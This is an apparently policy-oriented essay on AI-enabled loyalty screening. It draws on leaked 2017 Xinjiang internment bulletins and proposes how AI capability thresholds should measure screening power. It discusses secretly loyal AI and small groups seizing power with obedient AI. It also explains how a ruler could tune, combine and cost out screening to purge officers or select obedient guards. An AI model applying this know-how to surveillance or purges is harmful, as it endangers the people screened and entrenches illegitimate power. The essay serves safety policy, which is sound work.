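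Leaked bulletins from June 2017 show some of what the platform looked for. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) lists 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times in under two years. These were probably phone accounts, since the heading is "Disconnect". *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) covers 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become foreign citizens and applied for Chinese visas. People might do either for ordinary reasons, such as changing to a cheaper phone plan or visiting their parents.

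The command that ran the security campaign reported the results for one week in *Bulletin No. 14* (2017). Between 19 and 25 June, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. (The figures for the separate prefectures add up to 24,612, so somebody miscounted or mistyped.)

| What officials did with the people flagged | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
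| Were "temporarily unable" to detain them | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal charges | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" was the official name for the internment camps. Officials interned or detained 87% of the people flagged, excluding those the police were unable to detain. The bulletin has no category for people who turned out to be harmless. At most, they were among the 419 whose outcomes are missing from the table, unless some of those under surveillance were also considered harmless. If the police interned nearly everyone they could reach, the checks can't have done much to separate dangerous people from harmless ones. The week may have been unusual, because a senior security official had just called for the region to send more names to the prefectures.

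American agencies that screened staff with polygraphs ran short of investigators. The authorities in southern Xinjiang avoided such a shortage partly by having police, neighbourhood groups of ten households and visiting work teams do the checking, and partly by requiring little evidence to intern someone. The command told the police to preserve evidence of crimes and compile it for prosecutors, but only 706 of the people flagged that week were in criminal detention.

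Local officials noticed many errors. Some of the people flagged had moved away, some had phones or identity papers that belonged to somebody else, and some were dead but their papers were still in use. The command admitted these errors and complained that the people doing the checks were fearful and were handling cases poorly.

The bulletin told officials to try harder. It described people who were difficult to check as "risks within risks, hidden dangers in hidden dangers", and required officials to start a search if someone was dead or didn't exist. In a handwritten note on the bulletin, the security official Zhu Hailun asked the prefectures to step up their examinations. Checkers also had to enter anyone they found unreliable into the platform, so each round of checking could produce more flags for the next. The bulletin includes no way for a person to appeal.

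Public servants were an exception. The command listed them, along with university students, among the people whom local officials found "difficult to handle". It ordered any public official with no problem under the rules to clear the matter up with his work unit and write a guarantee, so a falsely flagged official faced some paperwork and probably some worry. A farmer flagged that week was much more likely to end up in a camp. The authorities could intern thousands of farmers without losing anyone they needed to run the region, but a ruler who screens his own officers loses every one he removes.

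## What AI capability thresholds for loyalty screening should measure

A ruler who could replace an officer with software would lose much less by dismissing him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups that replacing people with obedient AI could let a small group seize a state. To catch dangerous abilities early, AI companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Setting one for loyalty screening requires choosing what to measure, and precision, the obvious choice, would be misleading.

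### How screening could help a small group take power

Forethought also warns that the people who build AI could make it secretly loyal to themselves, and that a few people could have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Any of these would let someone take power with fewer human supporters, and Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history.

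A loyalty screen would weaken that check while people still hold the posts. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A leader with a good screen could station the battalions most likely to obey him near the capital and remove the commanders most likely to intervene. He wouldn't need robots or AI that surpasses the best human experts, which the scenarios in Forethought's report assume.

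Loyalty screening probably matters most in the years when a ruler has useful AI but still depends on thousands of people. Once machines do all the fighting and governing, there is hardly anyone left to screen. The ruler would still have to trust the few people who run the machines, but watching a few people closely takes little effort.

Forethought's report says little about capability thresholds for loyalty screening and doesn't propose a test of how well a model finds disloyal officials. It mentions surveillance mostly in passing, as something that cheap AI labour would expand. It recommends that companies and outside auditors test whether models are becoming dangerously good at military research, and that companies disclose abilities in fields such as hacking and persuasion.

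### What the current rules cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has four thresholds in the version that took effect in July 2026. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. The fourth covers AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could disrupt "the global balance of power", such as weapons, robotics and AI itself. None covers surveillance or loyalty screening.

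The research threshold comes closest to Forethought's concerns. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even their own chief executives from bypassing the model's usage rules. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) also assesses the risk from models that somebody has deliberately misaligned, and rates it as low. A model secretly loyal to one person would presumably count as deliberately misaligned.

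OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks also had no threshold for surveillance. OpenAI's April version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September version covered similar risks, plus harmful manipulation and misaligned models. Both companies may have changed their frameworks since.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mentions concentration of power only as one example of other serious risks they should consider. The AI Act, the law behind the code, doesn't apply to AI systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would exempt most loyalty screening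 of military officers.

Usage policies, which govern what customers may do with a model, come much closer to banning loyalty screens. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that the company rewrote its examples partly because of surveillance misuse it had seen in the past year. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the new rules forbid customers from tracking people without consent, building or improving surveillance tools, or having Claude recommend whom law enforcement should investigate. The rules also require qualified human oversight for decisions that affect someone's livelihood and tell customers to disclose that they used AI in them.

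These rules still allow consent-based tracking, so an army could make officers sign a consent form when they join and then screen their private messages, which the rules would otherwise seem to forbid. Human oversight wouldn't do much to restrain a ruler who accepts wrongful purges either, because he could have a colonel sign every dismissal. The duty to disclose would bother him more, since he wants to arrest everyone on the list before any of them can act.

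Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which takes effect on 12 November, lets the company warn, limit or cut off customers who break its rules. These measures work against a ministry that rents the company's model, but not against a ruler who runs a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are free to download.

### Why precision is the wrong measure

Suppose a developer decides that loyalty screening becomes dangerous when at least half of the people a system flags are disloyal. Two systems screen the same 100,000 officers, 100 of whom are plotters.

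| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers flagged | 20 | 5,085 |
| Plotters among them | 15 | 90 |
| Loyal officers among them | 5 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 75% | 1.8% |
| Plotters missed | 85 | 10 |

The threshold would put safeguards on System A and ignore System B. A ruler who has to prove each case in court would prefer System A, because he would win 15 of 20 cases with it and lose about 98 of every 100 with System B. A ruler who accepts wrongful purges would prefer System B, because it leaves ten plotters in their posts, while System A leaves 85.

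System B removes 75 more plotters than System A, but also 4,990 more loyal officers, or about 67 for each extra plotter. Under the cutoff rule, which compares the harm of a wrongful removal with the harm of a missed plotter, a ruler should choose System B only if he would accept losing at least that many loyal officers to remove one plotter. At the ratios attributed to Stalin and Yezhov, 19 and 10, System A would be the better choice.

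But those rulers wouldn't have to choose, because the two systems could be the same software. If the scores follow the same bell curves as before, raising System B's cutoff until it flags only five loyal officers would still flag about 17 plotters, which is slightly better than System A. So whether the software crossed the threshold would depend on where somebody had set the cutoff. A ruler could buy it with the loose setting, which counts as safe, and then change the setting as he liked.

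System B would also cross the 50% threshold in a group where one person in ten is disloyal, so the same model could pass or fail depending on the share of disloyal people the researchers included in their test data.

### Plotters found at a fixed removal rate

A better measure starts with what the ruler can afford. Fix the share of the corps that he removes, at 1%, 5% and 10%, and count how many plotters the screen finds each time. (This measure, the calculations for it and the replies to objections below are original reasoning. No developer is known to use anything like it.)

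The range covers a purge like the one in Turkey's armed forces, which removed about 3.8% of members. The result doesn't depend on a cutoff that someone can move later, and it hardly depends on the base rate as long as plotters are rare.

The developer should compare the screen with what a ruler could do without it. No government seems to publish how many plotters its vetting finds, so the table treats ordinary vetting as if it were as accurate as a polygraph with an index of 0.90, which is generous to ordinary vetting. The table also assumes that the text software spots a plotter as well as the average model in Loconte and colleagues' analysis spotted a single lie. All the figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.

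| Officers removed | Found at random | Vetting alone | Text software alone | Vetting and text software | System B's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 30 | 15 | 46 | 72 |
| 5% | 5 | 56 | 37 | 72 | 90 |
| 10% | 10 | 70 | 51 | 83 | 95 |

On its own, the text software is clearly worse than vetting, but a ruler who combined the two would find 72 plotters instead of 56 while flagging the same share of his officers, 5%. This assumes that the two methods make independent errors. If the software flags the same officers as the vetters do, it adds much less. So the test has to measure what a security service can do with and without the model, not just the model's own score.

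Informers need a separate comparison, because their results depend on the size of the plot. Suppose one officer in 20 secretly reports to the security service. If plotters recruited at random, a plot with 100 members would include at least one informer more than 99% of the time, but a plot with five members would include one only 23% of the time. Real plotters pick people they trust, so informers do worse than these figures. Software that searches messages for conspirators would therefore add little against large, careless plots but could add a lot against small ones. The developer should report results for large and small plots separately.

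Fixed removal rates work for rare plotters, but not for common kinds of disloyalty. If 30% of officers would refuse to fire on a crowd, removing 5% of officers gets rid of at most a sixth of those who would refuse, however good the screen is. A ruler can still use the scores to choose officers instead of removing them. Suppose he needs 1,000 officers for the units that guard the capital. About 300 would refuse if he picked them at random, but only about seven would if he picked the 1,000 with the lowest scores from the weak text software.

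The ruler loses almost nothing by passing over a loyal officer in this case, so false positives hardly matter. The estimate of seven is very optimistic, though. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve even at the extreme end, where real scores are least likely to do so, and the lowest scores may belong to the officers who are best at writing loyal messages. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the ruler would have a much more obedient guard than chance would give him. A threshold should include a test of this kind of selection, which needs only the same scores.

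### What screening and checking would cost

A screening method's accuracy matters less if the ruler can't afford to use the method. Suppose an officer sends and receives 2,500 words a day, or roughly 900,000 a year. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 60 hours to read them, so reading everything for 100,000 officers would take about 3,000 full-time staff. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), a language model could read one officer's messages for a year for $1.20, and all 100,000 officers' messages for about $120,000.

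Most of the effort then goes into checking the people flagged. If AI agents cut that work from a month per file to a day, the ruler could also use a lower cutoff. A cutoff that flagged 20% of loyal officers would catch 98 plotters but produce 20,078 files. Checking them all in a year would take about 1,670 investigators at a month per file, or 80 at a day per file. So a model that got much better at checking files could find more plotters even if it got no better at scoring officers.

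A developer should report the cost of scoring one person and the staff time needed to check one flagged person, alongside the number of plotters found. There is some precedent for including cost in a threshold. Anthropic's research threshold depends on whether models could replace all its researchers "at competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five.

### When AI can also fill the empty posts

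When a ruler wrongly removes an officer, part of the harm is the loss of the officer's work. If software can do half of what made the officer worth keeping, that harm roughly halves, and by the cutoff rule the ruler will accept about twice as many wrongful removals for each plotter he removes.

This makes separate thresholds unreliable. Suppose a developer requires safeguards when a model can either find 70 of the 100 plotters with 1% of officers removed or do the work of a quarter of the corps. A model that has the accuracy of the vetting column and can do the work of a tenth of the corps finds 30 plotters at 1%, so it is well below both thresholds. But a ruler with this model can remove a tenth of his officers and still have their work done, and at 10% the model finds 70 plotters. That is almost as many as System B's software finds at 1%, and System B's software would cross the screening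 threshold.

One test should cover both AI's ability to screen officers for disloyalty and its ability to replace them. It should measure how many plotters the screen finds when a ruler removes as many officers as automation lets him do without. A developer can't run this test on its own model alone, because a ruler could screen his officers with one company's model and replace them with another's.

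Software that writes supply orders can't lead an infantry company, so the removal rate rulers can tolerate will rise much faster for staff officers than for the commanders they most fear. Officers who learn that software is about to replace them also have a reason to join a plot now. If AI could do nearly everything, a ruler could dismiss everyone without screening, which is the future Forethought worries about most.

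### Testing without real plotters

The most practical objection is that no ethical test could use real plotters. A developer can't recruit people who are planning a coup, and a security service's files don't reliably show who was guilty.

A staged test can partly measure how well loyalty-screening software works. A developer could pay 1,100 volunteers to work in a simulated headquarters for several weeks, with email and phones, and secretly ask 100 of them to organise a plot, with a bonus for each one who isn't caught. If the software flagged 90 of the 100, its true sensitivity in that setting would probably be between 83% and 94%. If it flagged 50 of the 1,000 others, its false positive rate would probably be between 3.8% and 6.5%. The developer could use those two rates to work out results for a real corps, where plotters are much rarer. Measuring precision directly with 100 plotters, at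 one plotter per 1,000 people, would take 100,000 volunteers.

The paid volunteers would still be acting, like the mock criminals in the polygraph research, and would probably take fewer precautions than officers who face execution. The test would therefore tend to make the software look better than it is, so a poor result for the software would be fairly reassuring, while a good one would be a reason to look harder. A rough test like this may be enough for a threshold. Anthropic no longer ties its thresholds to fixed tests and instead asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, and a rough test can support or weaken that argument.

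### Who reads the results and who runs the screen

If a developer published a careful test, a ruler who purges without investigating would learn whether his screen works, and a detailed report might even tell him which signals to look for. So a developer should show the signals and the table of plotters found only to people who need to check its work. Anthropic's policy already allows its public reports to omit material that someone could use to do harm, while requiring it to share the full versions with at least 200 employees.

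This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Announcing that a model has crossed a threshold for loyalty screening also advertises it to rulers who want to screen for loyalty, but a developer that keeps quiet gives officers and courts no warning. This seems the hardest of the objections here to answer, and it is a good reason to announce new safeguards only in general terms.

The harm also depends on who uses the model. Software that finds plotters in an army could also find embezzlers in a bank, and a capability test can't tell these uses apart, but a threshold can take use into account. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies only to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. A threshold for loyalty screening could similarly require extra checks on any customer that scores soldiers, police or civil servants. Forethought points out that some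 misuse shows up only across many sessions, and recommends that companies log how people use their models and review the logs alongside each user's official duties. That would suit screening well, since a single request to summarise one major's emails looks like ordinary office work.

None of this helps once a developer has released a model's weights, because the developer can no longer see or stop what people do with them. The test therefore matters most before the developer decides whether to release them.

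Rulers don't need AI to purge people. Stalin used quotas, and the Turkish navy scored its officers with a spreadsheet, the FETÖ-Meter. AI should therefore be compared with simple tools instead of with nothing. If a language model finds no more plotters at a 5% removal rate than a spreadsheet does, it hasn't made the ruler any safer, and the threshold shouldn't apply. The model could still cause a terrible purge, because a ruler can use a useless list as a pretext. A threshold for power grabs isn't the right way to prevent that. Usage policies that forbid surveillance without consent, whatever its accuracy, seem better suited.

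### Whether accuracy helps the people screened

If a ruler is going to purge the army either way, better software spares loyal officers. At the accuracy in the vetting column, he has to remove 10,000 officers to find 70 plotters, and 9,930 of those removed are loyal. With System B's software, he can find 72 plotters by removing 1,000 officers, of whom 928 are loyal. About 9,000 more loyal officers keep their posts, so a safeguard that denied him the software would harm them.

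But the same improvement could lead a ruler to start a purge he would otherwise have avoided, as in Gregory and colleagues' model, where better information makes some rulers choose repression over elections. It would also leave him with fewer plotters to fear. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger, since it depends on how many rulers want to purge and hold back only because they lack a good list. Developers assessing a loyalty screen should report a lower false positive rate as something that helps the ruler and may or may not help his officers, not as a safety improvement.

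Some plotters threaten elected governments, as the officers behind Turkey's 2016 coup attempt did. A screen that had found them in time might have prevented about 250 deaths and the purge that followed. A developer can't judge from the number of plotters found whether a government deserves protecting. Safeguards can address this a little better, for example by allowing such a screen only where independent judges review every dismissal. A government under that kind of review would have little use for System B's list of 5,085 names and would probably choose System A's list of 20.
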